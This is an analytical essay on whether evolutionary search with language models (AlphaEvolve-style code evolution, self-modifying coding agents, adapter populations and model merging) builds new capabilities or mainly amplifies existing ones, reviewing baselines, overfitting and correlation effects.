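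If AlphaEvolve always built on its highest-scoring program, its database would soon fill with near-copies of that program. It can avoid this by evolving several mostly separate populations, called "islands". It can also use MAP-Elites, which groups programs by features such as length and complexity and keeps the best in each group. A short program with a middling score can then survive because it is the best short one, and its descendants may later outscore the current best program.

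Mutation is much less blind here than when researchers add random noise to weights. The language model can read the parent program, find a weakness and try a technique it learned in training. This should make useful changes more common, but it also makes selection's contribution harder to determine, since the model might have written an equally good program without seeing a parent.

### What happens without the evolution

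In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran that comparison on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve is closed, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system. They gave every method $20 per problem, the same family of models and the same basic prompt.

One of their two simple methods asks a model for many programs independently and keeps the best. The other, which they call sequential conditioned sampling, works in generations of 20 programs. It picks three programs at random from those that ran successfully in the last generation, shows them to the model with their scores, and asks for 20 more. After ten generations it starts again from scratch.

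| Problem | Better | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
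| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. On a separate set of ten programming problems, where each method could write 50 programs, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

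Sequential sampling is the more informative of the two because it has inheritance but almost no selection. Any program that runs can become a parent, and a higher score doesn't improve its chances. The method's success suggests that choosing parents by score added little at this budget. Some selection remains, because the model sees the three parents' scores and can borrow mainly from the best one, and the method returns the highest-scoring program at the end.

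Iteration did help on some problems. Sequential sampling beat independent sampling on four of the nine, tied on three and lost on two. On the Heilbronn problem, which asks for 11 points to be placed in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle, sequential sampling raised the result from 0.0334 to 0.0365, matching AlphaEvolve. The advantage was clearer in ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. Sequential sampling beat independent sampling in seven of them, and AIDE, a code evolution system built for such competitions, did so in eight. Programs for these competitions rarely run on the first attempt, so even the "independent" method needed a step that repeatedly fixed errors.

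The kissing number problem is the main reason to be cautious about generalising from $20 runs. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one of the same size. AlphaEvolve raised the best known answer in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593, while none of the $20 runs got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so the gap can't be credited to its selection method, but it shows that some results are far out of reach of a short search.

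Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. They think their conclusion holds for larger budgets, and point to later work on formal proofs in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. *CodeEvolve* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side, reporting that its system beat two other open systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Pipeline design can evidently matter, but beating two other pipelines is a weaker test than beating plain sampling if plain sampling already does as well as they do.

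### The largest gain came from changing the problem

In the uncertainty inequality problem, where the task is to find a function that makes a certain quantity as small as possible, every method in the table stopped at 0.3521. Earlier mathematicians built the function from a short sum of standard polynomials and reached 0.3523 by adjusting the coefficients. AlphaEvolve used the same form, so its search could only find better coefficients.

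Gideoni and colleagues allowed twice as many terms in the sum and rescaled the polynomials to reduce numerical errors. Independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve then all reached a bound of 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. Search within the old form had improved the bound by 0.0002, and the new form improved it by a further 0.0039, about twenty times as much.

They also artificially narrowed some problems. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods got stuck at 2.514 instead of about 2.636. When the step function in the Erdős problem had only ten steps, all three got 0.3824 instead of about 0.381. In each case the methods reached nearly the same limit, which the person who set up the problem had determined.

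This is good evidence that the supply of variation matters more than selection. It also shows one way a leap can happen, since the best bound stayed at 0.3521 for a long time and then dropped. But the drop was entirely due to a person, not the evolutionary search. A system that could rewrite its own problem in this way would be much closer to the open-ended search described earlier. It would also need a safeguard against making the problem easier.

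Hints from people also affect the results. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with its usual prompt, which includes advice about good circle packings, but in only one of three when the prompt left out that advice. The same advice made both simple methods slightly worse, perhaps because its writers had aimed it at ShinkaEvolve's mistakes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. When a published result gives only the final score, readers can easily attribute this work to the search.

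### Evolved agents that lost their lead

Mathematical bounds can be scored exactly. Gideoni and colleagues ran a noisier test in which ShinkaEvolve, an earlier system called ADAS, and independent sampling each designed agents for AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. Each design was a program that could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question. The researchers chose designs by their scores on the 2024 questions, asking each question three times, and then tested the winners on the 2025 questions.

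Every selected design lost more than 10% in accuracy on the 2025 questions. Taking the most common of five or ten answers, which involves no search, lost only about 5% and scored higher on those questions than any selected design. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that can't fully explain the losses, because the selected designs also scored lower when the researchers ran them ten more times on the 2024 questions, another instance of the winner's curse. After retesting, ShinkaEvolve's design had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling.

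Retesting the most promising fifth of the designs before choosing a winner improved the results. Independent sampling then produced a design that beat the earlier winners and kept its lead on new questions. It was about as good as a majority vote among ten answers.

The problem also occurs when the evolved programs aren't agents. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) rescored evolved solutions to competitive programming problems on the private tests that decide the real contests. Two of the four systems studied had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem where both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve had appeared to make progress, OpenEvolve's changes raised its rating on the private tests by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered its rating by 1,610.

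### Many small steps or a few jumps?

Two studies of how code evolution progresses seem to disagree. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing and finding equations that fit data. Each run had 30 generations, usually with ten new candidates in each. They found that the best runs made frequent small improvements, while weak runs had occasional breakthroughs and then stagnated.

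*Relay, Don't Route* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the RelayEvolve system, studied 60 runs of 100 generations on three tasks. A typical run had only seven breakthroughs. The first 20 generations produced 76% of the total improvement with a cheap model and 79% with a stronger one. The paper concluded that progress usually comes in a few discrete jumps.

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "breakthrough". Zhang, Chen and colleagues count any new best score, however small the gain, and Luo and colleagues appear to do the same. Suppose two runs each gain 40 points in seven breakthroughs. One might gain about six points each time, while the other gains 34 points once and one point each of the other six times. Both runs have seven breakthroughs, but only the second contains a leap. A plot of the best score so far is always a staircase, because it stays level until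 a variant beats the record, so its overall shape doesn't show whether progress came in leaps.

The number of breakthroughs also depends on how many candidates a generation contains. A generation is one new program in the RelayEvolve runs but usually ten in the other study, where it counts as at most one breakthrough even if several candidates beat the old record.

A simple calculation helps to show what the RelayEvolve numbers mean. Imagine a run that draws 100 unrelated programs from a fixed distribution, with no inheritance or selection of parents. The nth program has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of record-setters is

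1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

About 3.6 of these should come in the first 20 draws. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 will typically be 1.87 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.51. So the first 20 draws provide about 74% of the total gain over an average program. The real runs look rather similar, with a median of seven breakthroughs and 76% to 79% of the gain in the first 20 generations.

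This doesn't show that the runs were only sampling, since an evolving population could follow the same curve for other reasons. But we should expect a few breakthroughs, mostly early, even when nothing accumulates, so they are not evidence of sudden new abilities.

The finding that frequent breakthroughs predict success has a related problem. A run's total gain is the sum of its breakthroughs, so runs with more of them will tend to end higher almost by definition. Breakthroughs were also most common early on, as in the other study. An experiment by Zhang, Chen and colleagues provides better evidence. They replaced a growing share of the candidates with ones from a model that solved the task directly about as well but was worse at improving on parent candidates. Final scores fell sharply in route planning and in packing items into bins, and less consistently in prompt writing.

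The ability to improve a given solution therefore seems partly separate from the ability to produce a good one. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 42.8 when it attempted the tasks directly, compared with GPT-4o's 53.3, but after evolution it led 81.6 to 77.4. These models are much weaker than the best of late 2026, and newer ones may not show the same pattern. Producing unusual candidates did not predict success either. Novelty helped mainly when a generation's candidates stayed close together in an already promising area.

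Luo and colleagues found that a run's rank after 20 generations only weakly predicted its final rank, with a correlation of 0.32. After 50 generations the correlation was 0.62. A developer who selects among whole runs and drops the trailing ones early would often drop the run that would have finished best.

### What changes between one record and the next

Scores alone can't show whether a program improved because of a new idea or better settings. Pelleriti and colleagues therefore recorded every program in 121 runs by four systems on six mathematical and ten competitive programming tasks. They describe the typical run as "jackpot-then-flat". The best program usually descended from the starting program in a few steps, with a median of six in mathematics and four in competitive programming. Most of the budget went to unproductive branches.

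In mathematics, the last improvement typically came about three quarters of the way through a run. This is compatible with RelayEvolve's early gains because a late improvement can be tiny. It may also come from changing constants in the program while the method stays the same. For example, a program that packs circles might score higher after a change to how far it moves a circle or how many starting positions it tries.

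To see how much this mattered, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their constants, using a standard optimisation method and only 24 test runs per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program evolution had produced by the end of the run. In the most extreme case, evolution finished at 0.521, while tuning a program from halfway through the run gave 0.886. Fifteen cases is a small sample, but this is strong evidence that the later part of such runs often does little more than adjust numbers.

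Structural changes were rarer and more useful. Edits that changed a program's overall design had about 1.55 times the odds of improving the score compared with other edits. Edits that brought in an outside software library had 3.6 times the odds, although this figure rests on only 104 edits. A library supplies an ability that other people built and that the model learned about in training, so a program's score can jump without the search having built anything new.

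Pelleriti and colleagues also tried to repeat 36 breakthroughs by giving a model exactly the same prompt ten times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but they typically reached 76% of its score. They take this to mean that the gain is broadly reproducible from the same context. I expect that depends on the parent's score more than they suggest. If the parent had already reached 90% of the breakthrough's score, a program at 76% would be worse than the parent, and the original success would look more like luck.

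### Language models tend to rewrite programs in familiar ways

About 30% of the lines added to programs in those 121 runs were exact copies of lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of the runs. Some of these copies are probably trivial, such as a line with a single bracket, but the models still seem to have spent part of the search repeating earlier work.

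Selection could cause this by repeatedly favouring the same solutions. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tested this explanation in *Mutation Without Variation* by removing selection. They asked a model to modify a small program, then to modify the result, and so on for 300 steps, and they accepted every valid program. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a simple language with commands such as "turn left" and "if there is a wall ahead". They counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", which ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

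With 50 differently worded prompts and three starting programs, the typical chain of 300 rewrites visited only about ten skeletons. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. Ordinary random mutation, which replaces part of a program with a randomly generated piece, visited about 143 from the same starting programs. So the language allowed many other skeletons, most of which the model did not produce.

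Variety depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Asking for "a small mutation" gave an average of 1.7 skeletons, while asking for "exploratory modifications" gave 140, about as many as random mutation. Variety also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons. Reasoning increased variety in both models the researchers tested it on. Convergence therefore seems to be a common tendency of these models rather than a fixed limit, and newer models that reason at length may converge less.

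Variety is also not always useful. Random mutation produces many forms, but most would presumably do nothing worthwhile, and a model may return to familiar forms because they work. But if a new ability needs a form the model almost never writes, cumulative selection would gain little from more generations with the same model and prompt, as the amplification view predicts.

Recombination might help. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) splice together parts of different answers instead of only extending one at a time. They also have the model break the problem into smaller goals, so that an incomplete answer can earn partial credit. They argue mathematically that long answers sampled from a model nearly all fall within a narrow band of probability, whereas spliced answers have some chance of falling outside it. The argument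 depends on assumptions about how the model generates text, and an answer outside the band may not be any good. Still, splicing offers a way past the limit on best-of-N sampling, because two halves that the model writes only occasionally can form a whole that it would almost never write at once.

### Agents that modify their own code

So far the evolving program has been a solution to some outside problem, but in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) the evolving program is the agent that does the rewriting. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a test instead of a proof.

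Their system begins with one simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent looks at records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new agent joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Only the agent's code changes, and the language models that power it keep the same weights. The agents use Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they edit their own code.

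After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on a subset of up to 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks had risen from 20% to 50%, again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model. A 30-point gain on that many tasks is too large to be luck. A separate run used OpenAI's o3-mini and tested the agents on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent from that run scored 30.7%, against 14.2% for the original, so its lead was smaller on the larger test.

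The improvements were sensible and fairly ordinary. The agent gained tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing a specific piece of text. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best, which is a clear case of amplification. A fair test of whether the improved agent could solve new kinds of tasks would also give the original agent several attempts, and count a task as solved if any attempt worked.

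Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only the highest scorer would have ended that line, as it would have ended some of the lines that led to EQU in Avida. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version with no archive, and it did worse on both benchmarks because one bad change made every later improvement harder. However, that version always built on the most recent working agent rather than the best one so far, so the result shows that being able to return to earlier agents is valuable, but not that an archive beats keeping only the best agent.

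In another version, the original agent made all the changes without using any of the improved code. This version improved at first, then levelled off well before the full system did. This is perhaps the most interesting evidence that selection can build new abilities. It suggests that selection improved the source of variation as well as the variants, since a better coding agent makes better changes to coding agents. However, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed, and each run took about two weeks, so repeating the experiment is slow.

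The agent evolved on SWE-bench also worked with models that weren't used in that run, as its scores on 200 SWE-bench tasks show.

| Model inside the agent | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The accumulated changes were therefore not specific to one model. But the second row also fits the amplification view very well. Better tools immediately raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 40.5 points, without any selection on its own results. The model must already have been able to do most of the necessary work, and the original agent was limiting it. Someone who saw only those two scores would report a leap. The same evolved agent also doubled the original's score on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with an increase from 20.0% to 24.5%.

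Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine have changed different parts of its loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. This measure is close to the lineage exponent in Harris's model, and it should help when an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has improved in several domains. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps that procedure fixed, but even with Hyperagents, somebody still has to decide what counts as a better score.

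### Training the model during the search

If the model keeps producing the same kinds of changes, a developer can try changing the model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which continues to train a language model by reinforcement learning while it works on a single problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average quality of a model's answers, but a discovery needs only one excellent answer, so TTT-Discover puts most weight on the most promising attempts. Using an open model, it set new records on almost every problem its developers tried. It also beat ThetaEvolve, another method that trains during the search, when both used the same model and amount of computation.

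This seems to support the view that search with a fixed model reaches a limit that training can remove, but a later result makes that less clear. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) keeps the weights fixed and evolves a memory that the model can draw on. In tests with three models and five tasks, within the TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve frameworks, this did better than both plain search and training. On all three tasks in the TTT-Discover framework, it passed the trained models' final scores within 25 steps. With one model, it also needed over 80% less computation than training.

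As a compromise, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, and leaves the larger task of producing solutions to a separate, fixed model. The reasoning is that strategy needs to change during a search more than coding ability does.

A search can store what it has learned in weights, in a memory or in the programs themselves. Weights don't appear to be the best place for these tasks, which all have automatic scores and solutions that can fit in a program. Training may still have an advantage when a model lacks a skill that is hard to write down.

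### A record is not the same as a more capable system

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that a record can fall far short of a new ability. The problem is to place as many ones as possible in a grid so that no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine of their crossings. The researchers used OpenEvolve and existing models to find a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns with 116 ones. Earlier work had proved that no such grid could have more, so this settled the exact answer for that size. They also settled two other sizes and gave the first explicit lower bounds for 41 more, for under $30 per size.

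These are new mathematical results, and they came from models whose weights never changed. Yet two of the seven programs examined in detail do little except print a finished grid, so they are useless for any other problem. Three others remove some of the ones from a grid and then carefully add more back, a strategy that might work for other sizes. The search was also inconsistent, matching the best known answer for only four of the seven sizes where mathematicians already had one.

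Cheap models were good enough to write a basic program, but the last improvements needed a stronger model. RelayEvolve's experiments fit this pattern, with the cheap model making 82% to 101% of the stronger model's progress in the first 20 generations. The difficult final steps seem to depend on how good the model was before the search began.

A developer can test whether a search has produced a more capable system by freezing the final program and trying it on problems not used in the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent does fairly well on this test. A program that only prints a fixed grid can't pass it, although the grid may be more valuable to a mathematician.

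A developer can also train a model on what a search finds. Xu, Qi and colleagues did this with questions that require combining several facts. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO lowered a three-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 4.0% to 2.1%, because the model found too few good answers to learn from. Evolutionary search found more good answers, and training on them improved the model. Because that gain is in the weights, every later variant made from the model starts with it.

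## How do shared weights change what selection can do?

Variants made from the same model inherit the gains and weaknesses in its weights. They therefore resemble one another, which gives selection less to choose from. But shared weights also let a developer copy a gain from one variant to all the others, or combine gains from separate variants. The balance between these effects depends on how the variants share their weights.

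### Copies, adapters and descendants

Identical copies run the same weights with different prompts, memories or tools, and they can inherit only text. A prompt or a page of notes that helps one copy should help any other, so selection among copies is a search for better text. If the model can't solve a problem with any of that text, running 1,000 copies won't solve it either.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that vote or debate. Adding identical agents soon stopped helping because their outputs overlapped so much. Two suitably different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. Giving agents different personas in the prompt helped only a little. In groups of 16 voters that drew on the same three models, personas raised accuracy from 89.7% to 92.1% on GSM8K and from 84.9% to 88.9% on ARC,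 a set of science questions.

Variants can also share a frozen base model and differ only in small add-ons called adapters, usually LoRA corrections. A descendant can inherit a whole adapter or parts of two. Training an adapter can change a variant more than a prompt can, but every variant still relies on the base model for most of its knowledge, so gaps in that knowledge probably show up in all of them.

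Variants made by separately training copies of one base model have the most room to differ, because training can change any of their weights, and a copy inherits all of those changes. They can still be very similar. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For two Llama models, one of which adds vision to a related language model, the figure was 97%.

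This agreement also has causes other than ancestry. On another leaderboard, with 349 open models, a shared architecture raised agreement by about eight percentage points and a shared developer by about seven. But accurate models also tended to agree on wrong answers when they shared neither.

### How much correlation costs

Suppose the variants' abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and any two variants have a correlation of r. *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) gives a convenient way to write such quantities:

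Xᵢ = √r · Z₀ + √(1 − r) · Zᵢ

Z₀ is a random draw that all the variants share, such as the quality of their base model, and Zᵢ is each variant's own draw. Picking the best variant does nothing about Z₀, which is the same for all of them. It can only find the highest Zᵢ, and so

expected lead of the best = √(1 − r) × expected lead of the best of N unrelated variants

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) showed more generally how to get results for correlated draws from results for independent ones. The table applies the formula to 100 variants.

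| Correlation between variants | Expected lead of the best of 100, in standard deviations | Unrelated variants needed for the same lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 16 |
| 0.77 | 1.20 | 5 or 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | fewer than 3 |

The value 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It is the average correlation between the models' errors, which for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3. It measures similarity in errors on single questions, not in overall ability, so it is only a rough guide to r. But these models come from three different companies, and closely related models could easily be more alike.

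If a developer has measured the spread of ability within a family of variants, applying the formula to that spread would count the reduction twice. The formula is useful earlier, when the developer is deciding whether to fill a population with related or unrelated models.

Correlation matters even more for rare abilities. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, uses the mathematics of population genetics to describe populations of models. If each of N models has an ability with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between models in whether they have it, the chance that at least one has it is

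ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

With 20 unrelated models and q = 5%, the formula gives the 64% calculated earlier for separate training runs. This falls to 35% at ρ = 0.5 and 11% at ρ = 0.9. But at ρ = 0.9, under the same assumptions, there is also a 4.5% chance that all 20 models have the ability. Closely related models are less likely to include one with the ability, but when they do, the average score can jump along with the best score.

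### One gain, every instance

Adapters are small enough to copy very easily. The base model may take up tens of gigabytes, while an adapter takes up tens of megabytes, and one running copy of the base can serve many adapters. Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026) used adapters in *PopuLoRA* to evolve four "teachers" and four "students" on one frozen seven-billion-parameter model. The teachers write programming problems and the students try to solve them. A teacher's reward for a valid problem is 1 minus its student's success rate, or zero if the student never succeeds, so problems that are hard but possible earn the most.

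Every ten training steps, the system replaces the lowest-ranked quarter of each group with children of higher-ranked members. Some children are copies with random changes, some take each layer from one of two parents, and some add the two parents' corrections together with extra weight, which can push the child beyond either parent. Each child takes seconds to make and then goes straight back into training.

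The baseline was a single adapter that wrote problems for itself. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, the population averaged 27.0% and the single adapter scored 17.3%. On seven mathematics tests, the population averaged 38.2% and the single adapter averaged 34.1%, although neither had trained on mathematics problems. Even the weakest of the population's eight members scored higher overall than the single adapter.

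Much of this advantage may have come from having separate teachers set the problems. The single adapter learned to write problems it could already solve, and its success rate levelled off near the top. In the population, the students' success rate kept rising and falling as the teachers found harder problems. The researchers also matched computation per adapter, so the whole population used several times as much as the single adapter. Since all eight adapters improved, the result looks more like a gain that spread through the population than a sudden jump by one rare variant.

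Copying can still make users see a sudden improvement. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 instances of a model and one variant acquires a useful ability. If that variant left twice as many copies per generation as the others, its descendants would become the majority in about 14 generations. The developer can instead install the variant's adapter on every instance in one update. The discovery may still have been slow. An ES run that gains a tenth of a point per round will gain 30 points in 300 rounds, but users who see only the old and new releases will see a 30-point jump.

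The same update also copies any defect. If the new adapter fails on a certain kind of request, all 10,000 instances will fail on that kind of request, and asking a second instance to check the answer may not help much.

### Uniting gains found separately

Merging is meant to keep the gains of several variants, whereas copying spreads the gain of only one. Abrantes and colleagues tested merging on two models with the Llama 2 architecture, one specialised in mathematics and the other in acting as an agent. Their method, M2N2, divides a limited number of points for each test question among the models, so a model scores higher by answering questions that the others miss. It also chooses the second model in each merge for its success where the first one fails.

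The last row of the table shows what a developer would get by keeping both parents and sending each task to the right one.

| Model | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Online shopping (WebShop) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Agent parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| Merge by an earlier method (CMA-ES) | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |
| Merge by M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Both parents, kept separate | 74.2 | 88.9 | 81.6 |

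The merged model has a higher average score than either parent, but it is worse than each parent at that parent's speciality. It lost nearly half of the mathematics score. Merging produced a good generalist here, but a developer with room for two models would do better to keep both parents.

*Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (2024) describes an earlier method that began with three eight-billion-parameter models, one specialized in programming, one in database work and one in operating-system tasks. The method keeps an archive with a place for each combination of skill levels, and treats each skill in turn as the one to improve. Sakana AI's *Population-based Model Merging via Quality Diversity* explains that mutation adjusts the main components of a model's changes instead of adding noise everywhere, so that child models can surpass their parents. The resulting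 models had a broader range of skills than the specialists and performed about as well as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

*Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) reports improving on the best starting model through merging, mutation and selection, with only 200 examples per task. The largest relative gain in experiments on 12 datasets was 54.8%, but a relative gain can look large when the starting score is low.

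Gilestro trained three adapters on the same base model, one each for list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, then merged them. Over all three kinds of task, the merged models outscored the best specialist by 0.65 to 0.59 with a half-billion-parameter base, 0.87 to 0.81 with a seven-billion-parameter base, and 0.66 to 0.61 with a different 1.7-billion-parameter base. Sexual reproduction has a corresponding advantage, which biologists call the Fisher–Muller effect, because it can bring together useful mutations that arose in different individuals.

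On harder versions of the tasks, the seven-billion-parameter merge only matched the best specialist, at 0.41. Routing, which keeps the specialists separate and sends each question to the right one, scored 0.50. Averaging the adapters weakens each specialist's changes. This did little harm on easy tasks because the base model could already nearly solve them, but the hard tasks needed the changes at full strength.

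### Can a merged model do something that no parent could?

A merged model that has a higher average score than any of its parents is only weak evidence of a new ability. In the clearest case, Gilestro took two small image classifiers that had each learned half of the classes and forgotten the other half. Each scored about 0.50 on all the classes, and averaging their weights produced a model that scored 0.955. The best score nearly doubled in one step, but every class was already recognised by one of the two parents.

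*Model Swarms* (2024) tried to test for new abilities directly, using questions that every starting model had answered wrongly. After a collaborative search through the models' weights, at least one model answered 36.0% to 53.5% of these questions correctly. The paper takes this as evidence of new skills. But models often get a question right on a second try after failing the first. On a question with four options, three random guesses include the right answer 58% of the time. A fair comparison would give the starting models the same number of extra attempts.

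Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) included such a comparison in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. Their system, AC/DC, evolves tasks alongside models. A large model writes new tasks and makes them harder or easier depending on how many of the current models pass. The system drops tasks that no model can solve. It creates new models by merging existing ones and making small random changes, and its archive favours models that solve tasks stronger models don't. At the end, the researchers chose three or eight models and measured their coverage on standard benchmarks.

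The table shows the difference in coverage, in percentage points. The "experts" are ready-made models for programming, mathematics and general use. The "samples" are repeated answers from the general-use model.

| Base model | 3 evolved models against 3 experts | 3 evolved models against 3 samples | 8 evolved models against 8 samples | 8 evolved models against one GPT-4o answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
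| Qwen2 7B | +2.06 | −0.45 | −1.04 | +2.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +4.40 | +0.40 | +0.61 | +6.95 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.21 | +0.49 | +1.54 | +10.71 |
| DeepSeek V1 7B | +9.69 | +9.35 | +7.04 | −7.72 |
| Average | +3.99 | +2.45 | +2.04 | +2.99 |

The lead over GPT-4o is not very informative because it compares eight attempts with one. When a selection method picked one answer from the eight Qwen2 models, the score was about nine points below GPT-4o's. The comparison with repeated samples is much fairer, but nearly all of the average gain comes from the DeepSeek models. For the three Qwen families, eight evolved models beat eight samples by only about 0.4 points on average. The DeepSeek result is the best evidence that the evolved models sometimes solve problems that ordinary sampling misses.

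Merging should have its strongest effect on tasks that need several skills at once. Suppose a task has five steps, and each of five specialists does its own step correctly 90% of the time and the other four 1% of the time. Each specialist would complete the whole task about once in 100 million attempts. A merged model that did every step correctly 70% of the time would complete it 17% of the time. Nobody could have obtained that ability by sampling from one specialist, so it would count as new, and it would appear in a single merge. But the specialists already had the skill for each step, and a program that passed the work from one specialist to the next would succeed 59% of the time.

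The language-model tests above mostly score each skill separately, so they can't detect this. An image experiment by Abrantes and colleagues comes closer to doing so. Only one of their four starting models had been trained specifically on Japanese prompts, and some of the others were better with English ones. The researchers scored how far generated images differed statistically from real photographs, using Japanese captions for the Japanese model and the merged model. The best parent scored 18.20 and the merged model 13.21, where lower is better. The merged model also responded well to English, although selection had used only Japanese captions. It seems to have combined one parent's ability to follow Japanese prompts with the others' ability to generate pictures in the same image, which is an advance on any of the parents but still a combination of abilities they already had.

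### When lineages can no longer merge

Abrantes and colleagues warn that merging becomes impractical when models move too far from their common base. Gilestro argues that this distance is usually harmless, and that merging fails when the models being merged have learned to answer the same kind of question in contradictory ways.

Averaging two networks can fail simply because they do the same calculation with their internal units in a different order, so the average mixes unrelated units. Gilestro measured how much worse a merged image classifier was than its parents. Putting the units in matching order cut the extra error from 0.04 to 0.001 for two networks that had learned the same task from different random starts, but left it at about 0.50 for two that had learned conflicting labels for the same images. As he raised the share of classes in conflict, the merged model's accuracy fell from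 0.97 to 0.03.

Language models behaved similarly. He taught two specialists opposite conventions for requests such as "sort this list", which doesn't specify a direction. When the conventions fully conflicted, each specialist scored between 0.23 and 0.25 on those requests, while the merged models scored 0.02, 0.12 and 0.16 in three runs. Specialists in unrelated tasks merged better after longer training. Accuracy rose from 0.76 after one pass through the data to 0.95 after twelve.

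This suggests testing the parents before merging by asking both the same questions and counting their disagreements, which takes little compute. Across 39 pairs of specialists, disagreement correlated with the damage from merging at 0.45, while the distance between the parents' weights had no detectable relationship with the damage. The correlation is modest, the experiments were small, and Gilestro cites other work in which long training did harm merging. His result is good evidence that conflict can break a merge, but weaker evidence that distance between weights never does.

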